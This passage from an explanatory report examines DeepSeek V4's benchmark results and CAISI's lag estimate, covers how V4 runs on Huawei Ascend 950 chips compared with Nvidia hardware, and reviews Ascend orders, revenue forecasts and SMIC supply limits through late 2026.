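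DeepSeek ran these agent tests in its own framework, which gave V4 a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps per task. Self-reported scores like these tend to be somewhat flattering, because a developer can choose a set-up that suits its model.

DeepSeek also ran a private test based on its own engineers' work. More than 50 engineers contributed about 200 tasks, including new features, bug fixes and rewrites of existing code, and DeepSeek kept 30 after quality checks. V4-Pro passed 67%. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's previous top model, passed 70%, or 73% with extended reasoning, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47%. The best model in the comparison passed 80%. The results support DeepSeek's claim that V4-Pro is well ahead of Sonnet 4.5, but the test is too small to rank V4-Pro against Opus 4.5, because the difference between 67% and 70% is one task.

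In a survey of 85 DeepSeek staff who used V4-Pro for coding, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model, and another 39% leaned towards yes. They complained that it made trivial mistakes, misread vague instructions and sometimes overthought. The staff were judging their employer's product, but their complaints are informative because the benchmarks do not measure how a model handles vague instructions.

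### Long-context results

DeepSeek tested V4's long-context performance on two benchmarks at a million tokens. MRCR, published by OpenAI, measures retrieval. The model is given a very long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and must reproduce the answer to a particular one. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the original. CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use, tests how well the model answers questions about a large collection of documents.

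V4-Pro came second on both, 9 to 10 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 to 8 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek retested the two rivals with the same settings as V4-Pro. It left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of the queries, so the ranking lacks one of the strongest competitors.

V4's retrieval was stable up to about 128,000 tokens of its million-token context window and declined visibly beyond that. This may be partly because a layer reads only 1,024 of 250,000 entries, but models without V4's compression also tend to get worse as texts grow longer, and DeepSeek published no test that separates the two causes. Without reasoning, V4-Pro's MRCR score fell from 83.5 to 44.7 and its CorpusQA score from 62.0 to 35.6. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money would get much weaker long-context results than the ones DeepSeek advertised.

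V4's main long-context achievement is therefore its efficiency. At a million tokens, V4-Pro was clearly less accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 but still good enough to be useful, and its cache needed a tenth of the memory that DeepSeek's previous model would have used.

### Three to six months behind, or eight

*DeepSeek-V4* describes V4-Pro as slightly weaker than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek's engineers estimated from this that it trails the leading models by about 3 to 6 months. The estimate covers reasoning, one of V4's strongest areas. For agent tasks, they wrote only that V4-Pro was slightly worse than the leading closed models.

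CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4-Pro in April and published its results on 1 May. It found that V4-Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested but was about 8 months behind the frontier, performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI noted that V4-Pro looked similar to models only 2 months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

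CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields.

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% | 41% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% | 87% |
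| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% | – |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
| Overall rating | 800 | 999 | 1260 | 749 |

To get from these scores to a single rating, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

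*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the method accounts for each task's difficulty, it can fairly compare models that were not all given the same tests, unlike a plain average. CAISI weighted the five fields equally and scaled the ratings so that 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task. On a task that V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI then plotted the ratings of 35 models against their release dates, drew separate trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models, and measured the gap between the lines in months.

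V4-Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 in science and slightly better in mathematics. It was far behind on three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges; PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another language; and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require finding an unfamiliar rule. PortBench matters most for the claims about V4's coding. V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified but by 34 on PortBench.

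### Objections to CAISI's estimate

CAISI is not a neutral party, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls, and a finding that Chinese models are well behind suits the department. DeepSeek has the opposite interest. In response to the suspicion that it picked unfavourable tests, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. That rules out choosing tests by their outcome, but the benchmarks could still happen to suit American models.

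A more technical objection is that the result depends heavily on a few tests. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each in the published table, so each counts for a fifth of the total, and PortBench counts for a tenth. V4-Pro did badly on these three tests, which together make up half the total. Its cybersecurity score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran it on only some of the hacking challenges and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. With different weights, the lag could easily have been 5 or 6 months, since V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 in two of the five fields.

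Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released. But there is a good reason to keep a test private, because the tasks in public benchmarks, and often their solutions, circulate on the internet, and models may absorb them in training. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are the two tests in its set that developers could not have trained on, and V4-Pro did much worse on both than its public scores would suggest. One would expect this if V4's public scores were somewhat inflated or if V4 were weaker at unfamiliar tasks, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

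CAISI's token limits may also have lowered V4-Pro's scores. CAISI allowed 500,000 tokens for a SWE-Bench Verified task and a million for a PortBench or hacking task, counted by a weighted formula. The V4 models use a lot of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*, a page from an independent benchmarking company, shows that a July update of V4-Flash wrote 210 million tokens in the company's tests, while the median for models of similar price was 62 million. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its token budgets and set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2 points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's table, but V4-Pro scored nearly 7 points lower. Either CAISI's conditions put V4-Pro at a disadvantage or DeepSeek's favoured it. In its defence, CAISI says it applied the same budgets and agent software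 to every model.

Finally, an evaluator can get poor results from a model by running it incorrectly. CAISI ran V4-Pro on Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The match suggests the setup was sound, but GPQA-Diamond consists of single questions, so the check would have missed a fault that appeared only in long agent runs. CAISI promised a fuller account of its method.

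The two estimates disagree less than they appear to. DeepSeek's covers reasoning benchmarks, and CAISI also found V4-Pro near the top in mathematics and science. CAISI's larger figure comes from the fields DeepSeek left out of its estimate. For a company choosing a model to write and repair its own software, CAISI's figure is probably the better guide, because the company's code is private and unfamiliar to the model. Neither estimate covers long contexts, and CAISI did not test them, so the claim that V4 was near the front in long-context work still rests on DeepSeek's own measurements.

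### Where the V4 family stands in late 2026

By December 2026 the April models were no longer DeepSeek's best. The company updated both over the summer, and on 10 September it released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. The new model uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, and it can also process images. DeepSeek (2026) reported that V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro and needed a quarter as much fast memory for its KV cache as the previous generation. The company began phasing out V4-Pro and announced that from 14 September it would redirect its requests to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. Anyone can still run V4-Pro from the published weights.

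Independent testing confirmed that V4.1-Flash was better than V4-Pro, but not that it led the field. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis, which ranked V4.1-Flash above the August version of V4-Pro at about a quarter of the price per token. DeepSeek's own benchmarks showed V4.1-Flash ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that early outside tests suggested good value for money more than a clear lead in ability.

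The most useful current ranking is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company introduced a new version on 27 October and based 60% of it on private questions or answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave these scores:

| Model | Index score, 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
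| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights not yet released) | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October update | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 |

DeepSeek's model tied for first among open-weight models, but it scored 26 points below the leader and also trailed Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. In November the top score rose again, to 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The April version of V4-Pro would presumably score below 32.

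Coding was still a relative strength. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, the DeepSeek model scored 28%, the best result of any open-weight model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. The gap was far wider on scientific research tasks, where the DeepSeek model completed 13% and GPT-6 Astra completed 63%. The index no longer measures V4's long-context performance, because Artificial Analysis dropped that test from the October version.

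Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. The October update of V4.1 Flash scored 45 on the previous version, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, and 32 on the new one, although the model had not changed. The new tests are harder for all models, but they also widen the gaps between them. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 points behind on the new one. As in CAISI's evaluation, the gap grew when the evaluator relied more on private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists as retired several of the benchmarks on which DeepSeek compared V4 with its rivals in April, including LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond.

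DeepSeek does better in rankings based on real use. The website Arena ranks models by how well they serve people who use them for their own tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026), a short item that the Chinese news site DoNews generated automatically, reports that on 20 October the updated V4.1-Flash ranked first among open models for both agent work and web development, and 11th overall. The agent ranking used 7,498 real sessions, with a median cost of about 18 cents per task.

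None of these rankings measures the lag in months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, which is close to the lag CAISI measured for V4-Pro in the spring.

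## How V4 runs on Ascend 950PR chips

On 24 April 2026, hours after DeepSeek released V4, Huawei announced that its whole range of Ascend supernodes could run the model. The Ascend 950PR, the newest Ascend chip on sale, has circuits for the 4-bit numbers in which V4 stores most of its weights, and its links in a supernode are fast enough for V4's experts. Its memory is slow, though, and V4's small KV cache only partly makes up for that. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which also ran V4 from the first day, were about five times as powerful as the 950PR.

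### Huawei's announcements

*Huawei Ascend supernode to support Deepseek V4* (Che, Baptista and Master, 2026) reported Huawei's promise that its supernode of Ascend 950 chips would fully support V4. *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports support across the full supernode range, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* lists the A2, A3 and 950 series. The A2 and A3 generations use the 910B and 910C, so customers could also run V4 on Ascend chips they already owned.

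In a livestream the same day, Huawei's engineers described how they had adapted CANN and the chips to V4, and said that working with DeepSeek before the release had significantly improved inference (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). They claimed "day zero" support for both the 950PR and the 950DT. Huawei did not plan to release the 950DT until the fourth quarter, so the engineers presumably used early samples.

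According to *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* (Zhang, 2026), an article labelled as AI-written, Huawei fused kernels and ran several streams of work in parallel to make attention more efficient in long contexts, and it also converted parts of the model to shorter number formats.

These announcements concern inference, apart from sample code for training V4 on the A3 supernode, which Zhang describes as a way for companies to fine-tune the finished model. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, too, said only that it had completed "inference adaptation" on Ascend.

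Chips from other Chinese makers also had early support. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, announced on the same day that its FlagOS software could run V4-Flash on more than eight chip architectures, including those of Hygon and Moore Threads.

The launch coverage included few speed figures. BestHub's *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China's AI Chip Landscape* quotes 10 to 20 milliseconds per token and 4,700 tokens a second per card, but doesn't give the test conditions. These figures mean little without knowing the model, prompt length and number of chips.

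Huawei's CANN team published an optimisation guide with benchmark figures on the day V4 was released, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026). Readers have to convert the figures, because Huawei measures the time per step instead of the time per token. V4 has an extra module that predicts a few tokens ahead, and the main model checks those predictions in a single step. A step can therefore yield one token or several, depending on how predictable the text is. If a step takes 20 milliseconds, a user gets 125 tokens a second when steps yield 2.5 tokens on average, but only 75 when they yield 1.5. Shan and colleagues consider it fair to measure time per step, since the predictability of a customer's texts can't be known in advance. They also report that Huawei chips have served part of DeepSeek's own API since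 release day.

### The 950PR and 950DT

Huawei announced both chips in September 2025. They use the same compute die but different memory. In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's chairmen, promised 1,000 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) in FP8, 2,000 TFLOPS in FP4 and links of 2 terabytes a second.

Huawei chose the two kinds of memory to match the two stages of inference. In the first stage, prefill, a chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it generates the answer token by token, which requires moving a lot of data to and from memory. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and has cheaper, slower memory. According to Epoch AI, it has 128 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT is for decode and training, and Xu said it would have 144 gigabytes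 at 4 terabytes a second.

*Ascend 910*, Lockwood's reference page summarising Huawei's technical white paper, lists two versions of the 950PR, both slower than announced. The die has 36 matrix cores, but one version uses 32 of them and the other 28. Huawei may have switched off faulty cores so that it could still sell the dies, as chip makers often do. The 28-core version went on sale on 20 March 2026 in the Atlas 350, a card that fits into an ordinary server. The card has 112 gigabytes of memory, and its links are much slower than a supernode's.

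The 950DT also comes in several versions. The best one matches the announced specifications, but Huawei sells the Atlas 650E, an eight-chip server, with a version that has 96 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 144 and is about 20% slower at arithmetic.

The table compares these products with Nvidia's. Link speeds include both directions, and the Nvidia rows give peak speeds for ordinary (dense) matrices.

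| Chip | FP8 (TFLOPS) | FP4 (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 919 | 1,784 | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 950PR in the Atlas 350 | 804 | 1,561 | 112 | 1.4 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Ascend 950DT, best version | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 950DT in the Atlas 650E | 804 | 1,560 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | – | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
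| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

The 950PR has three times the H20's FP8 speed but 40% of its memory bandwidth, so it should process prompts faster than the H20 and generate answers more slowly. The H200 has about twice the 950PR's FP8 speed and three times its bandwidth, and the B200 has about five times as much of each. The 950DT would be a much closer match for the H200, with slightly more memory, about half the FP8 speed and 83% of the bandwidth.

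Huawei advertised the Atlas 350 as 2.87 times as fast as the H20. It was probably comparing their 16-bit speeds, 425 and 148 TFLOPS, which match that ratio. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) applies the ratio to FP4 arithmetic, and TrendForce relays a similar claim from Zhang Dixuan, the head of Huawei's Ascend business, but the H20 has no FP4 circuits.

Architects' Tech Alliance's *How DeepSeek V4 Uses Huawei Ascend 950PR to Outperform Nvidia H20* mistakenly uses the same ratio to claim that V4 itself runs 2.9 times as fast on Huawei's chip. Huawei was describing peak arithmetic speed, and had launched the card a month before V4 came out. The H20 could easily be faster in decode, since its memory is 2.86 times as fast as the Atlas 350's.

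### Storing the experts in FP4

V4 stores the weights of its routed experts, which make up nearly all of the model, in FP4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the format V4 uses, MXFP4, groups the numbers into blocks of 32 and gives each block a shared scale factor. Rounding to so few values would normally make a model less accurate, so DeepSeek simulated the rounding during post-training to help the model adapt to it.

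The main benefit is that V4 fits on fewer chips. At half a byte each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 800 gigabytes. The true size is closer to 875 gigabytes, because the scale factors add about 50 and the parameters outside the routed experts take up a full byte or more. V4-Pro therefore needs at least seven 950PRs, which have 128 gigabytes each, but seven would leave almost no room for the KV cache. Eight would leave about 150 gigabytes, enough for nearly 30 conversations of a million tokens at about 5 gigabytes each.

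The shipped products' smaller memory makes V4-Pro hard to fit. Eight Atlas 350 cards hold 896 gigabytes in total, so they could barely load the model. An Atlas 650E server has 768 gigabytes and cannot hold it, whereas eight 950DTs with the announced 144 gigabytes each would have had room to spare.

Ascend chips older than the 950 have no FP4 circuits, so they need more memory for the same model. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide from the open-source serving project vLLM, specifies two servers of the 910C generation, each with eight 128-gigabyte chips, which is about what one would expect at one byte per parameter. An example in Huawei's CANN code collection on GitCode converts even V4-Flash to 16-bit numbers to run it on this generation, which quadruples the size of the experts. The example is meant to demonstrate a compiler, and its developers warn that it is not best practice.

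FP4 does not yet make V4's arithmetic faster. V4 multiplies its FP4 weights by FP8 activations, the model's intermediate results, and *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing hardware does this no faster than it multiplies two FP8 numbers. Future chips could be a third more efficient at it. For V4 as released, the 950PR's relevant speed is therefore its 919 TFLOPS in FP8. The advertised FP4 speed would help only if engineers converted the activations to FP4 too. Engineers have since done this on Nvidia's chips, and PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports negligible loss of accuracy.

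A chip without FP4 circuits can also store FP4 weights, converting them just before it multiplies. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind the serving program SGLang, describes V4-Pro running this way on Nvidia's H20 in August. The 950PR's FP4 support is therefore convenient but not required for running V4.

### Slow memory and the smaller KV cache

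During decoding, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory at every step. Each read serves all the users in a batch, but a batch with many users uses almost every expert, so the chips read almost all of the weights. If V4-Pro is split across eight 950PRs, each chip holds about 109 gigabytes of weights and takes 68 milliseconds to read them at 1.6 terabytes a second. That limits each user to about 15 steps a second, even before adding the time for attention and communication. The same calculation gives 23 milliseconds for eight H200s and 14 for eight B200s.

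Huawei can get around this by using more chips. If 64 of them share the model, each holds about 14 gigabytes and can read it all in about 9 milliseconds. This is a rough minimum, because every chip also keeps its own copy of some weights. It shows why Huawei promoted supernodes for V4. It also suggests that the 10 to 20 milliseconds BestHub quotes came from a large group of chips, a light load, the smaller V4-Flash or the faster memory of the 950DT.

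The chip must also read the KV cache, and because each conversation has its own, one read cannot serve several users. With a million tokens of context, a 950PR would need 44 milliseconds to read DeepSeek-V3's cache for each new token. It could read V4-Pro's entire compressed cache in 3 milliseconds, and V4 reads only part of it for each token.

Two features of the 950 generation help with this cache. The first is native support for FP8, which the 910C lacks. V4 stores most of each cache entry in FP8 and only the part that records a token's position in 16 bits, which nearly halves the cache compared with using 16 bits throughout. The second is that the chips can fetch as little as 128 bytes from memory at a time, down from 512. Some of V4's layers select about a thousand cache entries scattered across a long text, and smaller fetches waste less bandwidth on the data around them.

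Shan and colleagues describe V4 as partly designed for inference on Ascend. This is plausible because DeepSeek and Huawei worked closely together. But V4's design is weak evidence for it, since a smaller cache saves memory and time on every chip, and DeepSeek's engineers say they made the cache smaller because of the resources long contexts require.

### Hiding communication behind computation

In each layer, a simple program sends the tokens to V4's experts, waits for them to arrive, runs the experts' two stages of matrix multiplication, and sends the results back. Because it does these steps one at a time, either the arithmetic units or the communication links are always idle.

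DeepSeek's engineers combined all four steps in one kernel. They divide the experts into small groups called waves, and a wave can start computing as soon as its tokens arrive. While the chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and returns the results of the one before. They found that communication takes less time than computation within a layer, so this schedule can hide nearly all of the communication time.

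They also worked out how fast the links have to be. Let *C* be a chip's arithmetic speed and *B* its link bandwidth. The transfers finish in time if

*C* / *B* ≤ (operations per token) / (bytes per token)

for one token and one expert. A token is a list of *h* numbers. The expert multiplies it by three matrices, each with *h* × *d* entries, where *d* is the width of the expert. Each entry takes one multiplication and one addition, so the total is 6*hd* operations. The token travels to the expert in FP8, at one byte per number, and the result returns in 16 bits, at two bytes per number, for a total of 3*h* bytes. Dividing one by the other cancels *h*:

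*C* / *B* ≤ 6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d*

V4-Pro's experts have a width of 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. Each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 TFLOPS.

The 950PR meets this condition easily. Huawei's announced figures, 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8 and 2 terabytes a second of link bandwidth, give a ratio of 500. However, Huawei's bandwidth figure adds up both directions of the link. A chip has to send 3*h* bytes and receive as many for each token it processes, so the speed in one direction is the better figure. The table applies it to the products above.

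| Connection | FP8 (TFLOPS) | Link, one way (GB/s) | Operations per byte (limit: 6,144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR (32 cores), full links | 919 | 1,008 | 910 |
| Atlas 350, four linked cards | 804 | 159 | 5,060 |
| Atlas 350, over the server's PCIe slots | 804 | 64 | 12,600 |
| 950DT, two linked Atlas 650E servers | 804 | 840 | 960 |
| 950DT, Atlas 650E over Ethernet | 804 | 50 | 16,100 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 450 | 660 |
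| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 450 | 4,400 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 900 | 5,000 |

A 950PR with its full links has nearly seven times the bandwidth it needs. In the Atlas 350, the same chip has barely enough, and only within a group of four cards. V4-Pro needs at least eight cards, so some traffic would have to take a slower route with too little bandwidth. A buyer who wants to run V4-Pro on 950PRs therefore has good reason to choose a supernode over separate cards.

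Meeting the condition means only that a chip's links need not slow its arithmetic, so a chip can meet it and still be slow. The H20 meets it most easily because its arithmetic is so slow. The formula also leaves out memory bandwidth, which is the 950PR's main weakness in decode, and the delay before each transfer starts, which matters when batches are small. It assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts. *DeepSeek-V4* also warns that a chip running its arithmetic, memory and links at full load together may exceed its power budget and slow down.

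DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.50 to 1.73 times when it compared this fused method with well-optimised code that lacked the fusion. Some accounts misread that figure as Ascend's lead over Nvidia. DeepSeek did not publish the speed of either company's chips, so the results show that the method works on both but not which is faster.

The kernel DeepSeek published at launch, MegaMoE, uses CUDA, so it runs on Nvidia chips and not on Ascend. Since 2024, Huawei has had its own operators that merge communication with computation. Shan and colleagues found these operators in a timed record of V4 running on 16 950DTs. (Their article refers to V4-Pro in its heading and V4-Flash in its text.) The chips also run several streams of operations at once, so the expert that handles every token finishes while the routed experts are still running. A small processor on each chip plans how to divide the attention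 work among the cores, which avoids a slower exchange with the server's main processor.

Most of V4's other kernels should be easier to port than MegaMoE. DeepSeek wrote them in TileLang, a higher-level kernel language than CUDA, and a version of TileLang exists for Ascend. The CANN example for V4-Flash replaces DeepSeek's kernels with Ascend versions, then uses a compiler to fuse more operations. This reduced computing time per step by about 20%, not counting communication. The time for one operation, part of mixing V4's four parallel signals, fell from 30 microseconds to 7.5.

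### V4 on Nvidia chips from the first day

Nvidia's lack of early access to V4 caused few problems on release day. Shan and colleagues found that the two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran V4-Pro on CUDA immediately, and that most published set-ups for newer chips worked without major problems. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) also announced launch-day software for reinforcement learning on V4, so outside support already went beyond inference.

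Nvidia demonstrated V4-Pro at more than 150 tokens a second per user on the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell chips much as a supernode links Ascends. Nvidia also reported 30 times the performance per watt of the H200 at a similar speed per user. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the chips, because the H200 tests on release day did not use V4's native FP4 weights.

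Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, did worse. One of its kernels was written for tokens represented by 4,096 numbers, as in V4-Flash, but V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message without fixing the kernel, and the program's default settings produced corrupted output for more than a week. SemiAnalysis wrote the fix. AMD's chips were almost unusable at first, generating one or two tokens a second per user, but AMD's engineers increased their throughput more than a hundredfold within a month.

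Having working support for V4 on release day was an achievement for Huawei. Shan and colleagues say that only CANN and CUDA had it, whereas only CUDA did when V3 and R1 came out. Cambricon also supported V4 that day, so their count is too low if it covers any working support, but it may be right for well-optimised support.

Launch speeds are a poor guide to what a chip can eventually do with V4. According to PyTorch, better software raised throughput on Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell model, from about 2,200 tokens a second per chip on release day to 11,200 in June. No like-for-like test of Ascend and Nvidia chips was available at launch. SemiAnalysis had figures for V4 on Huawei's chips by June, but it held them back until it could test Ascend, the H200 and the B200 by the same method.

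## Orders, supply and revenue, April to December 2026

After DeepSeek released V4, Chinese companies wanted more Ascend chips than Huawei could make. On 29 April 2026, five days after the release, Reuters cited three unnamed sources as saying that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were contacting Huawei about new orders for Ascend 950 chips. Two of the sources said cloud companies and firms that rent out GPUs were also scrambling to place orders. Huawei and the three companies did not reply to questions.

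The sources described enquiries, not signed contracts, and gave no quantities. ByteDance and Alibaba had been interested in the 950PR for months. Huawei sent out samples in January, the tests went well, and by March both companies were planning orders. If The Information was right about the advance orders, the big companies were seeking chips in late April beyond those they had already ordered, and smaller buyers were joining them.

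Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 through their cloud services on the day it came out, using hardware they already had. More chips would let them serve more users.

SMIC's shares rose 10% on the day DeepSeek released V4, before Reuters reported the new enquiries. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) described the rise as a sign that the split between Chinese and American chips had commercial momentum. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that shares in two of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, fell by more than 9% the same day, so V4 probably caused the rise. But a share price reflects what investors expect over many years. Some investors may also have believed that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips, as Gordon's article states, although Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's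 training.

### The $12 billion forecast

The Financial Times then reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up 60% from $7.5 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says the forecast is based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* notes that the revenue is projected, not confirmed. Huawei earns the money only when it delivers the chips, so the forecast also depends on SMIC making them in time.

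The Deep Dive reports that ByteDance, which had bought almost no Ascend chips before, committed more than $5.6 billion to them for 2026. That is nearly half the forecast total and more than the whole expected increase of $4.5 billion. If Huawei delivered ByteDance's entire order within the year, its other customers would spend about $6.4 billion, less than in 2025. Either ByteDance's order was delaying other buyers' orders, or Huawei expected to deliver part of it after 2026.

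The forecast also gives a rough idea of the price of a 950PR. Reuters' sources said Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of them in 2026. If they brought in the entire $12 billion, each would bring in

$12,000,000,000 / 750,000 = $16,000

The true average must be lower if other Ascend products, such as the 910C or 950DT, contribute to the revenue. If they brought in $3 billion, for example, the average 950PR would bring in $12,000. According to The Deep Dive, the 950PR accounted for most of Huawei's orders for the year, so it should bring in at least $6 billion of the revenue. That puts the average between $8,000 and $16,000.

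This range assumes that Huawei ships all 750,000 chips in 2026. If it shipped 500,000 and still took in $12 billion, the upper limit would be $24,000.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which implies average revenue of about $9,300 per chip. For 2026, Huawei planned 750,000 950PRs plus an unknown number of other chips. Unless there were many of those other chips, much of the forecast revenue growth would have to come from higher revenue per chip.

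Huawei's chip revenue for 2026 is not yet clear. In July, China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) still put the expected total at $12 billion, and no revised figure is known as of early December.

### SMIC's yields and the eight-month cycle

SMIC makes the 950PR with a process called N+3, which Tom's Hardware places in the 7-nanometre class. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China, so SMIC has to print the finest patterns with older machines, in several exposures instead of one. Each additional step takes time and can introduce defects.

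Defects hurt large chips most. If fatal defects fall at random on a wafer, with *D* of them per square centimetre on average, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*)

This is the yield, the share of dies that work. If *D* were 0.2, for illustration, 55% of dies measuring 3 square centimetres would work, and 30% of those measuring 6 square centimetres. Only half as many of the larger dies fit on a wafer, so doubling the area cuts the number of working dies by almost three-quarters. Tom's Hardware expects the 950PR to be much larger than an equivalent chip from TSMC, and reports that SMIC gets far fewer good dies per wafer. Huawei can still sell some of the faulty dies as chips with fewer working cores.

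Production time limited supply even more in 2026. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. A wafer that SMIC started on the day DeepSeek released V4 would have yielded finished chips in late December. The advance orders that The Information reported in early April would have helped only a little, because they came just a few weeks before the release.

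Huawei's 2026 output therefore depended almost entirely on decisions it made before V4 came out. The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die, so Huawei could still decide late which of them to build. That choice affects the mix of chips but not the number of dies.

SMIC is adding capacity, but mostly for later years. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to expand 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei is also adding two factories dedicated to its own chips.

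### Memory

Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that an HBM shortage would cut Ascend output by more than half in 2026. Huawei responded by developing its own memory, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and the faster HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026).

Huawei's partner for this memory is CXMT, whose limited output had worried Patel and colleagues. Tom's Hardware considered it unclear how quickly CXMT could increase production. If the fast memory is harder to make, a shortage would limit production of the 950DT first. The plan to ship 750,000 950PRs suggests that Huawei expected to have enough of the slower memory.

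### How extra demand affects prices and waiting times

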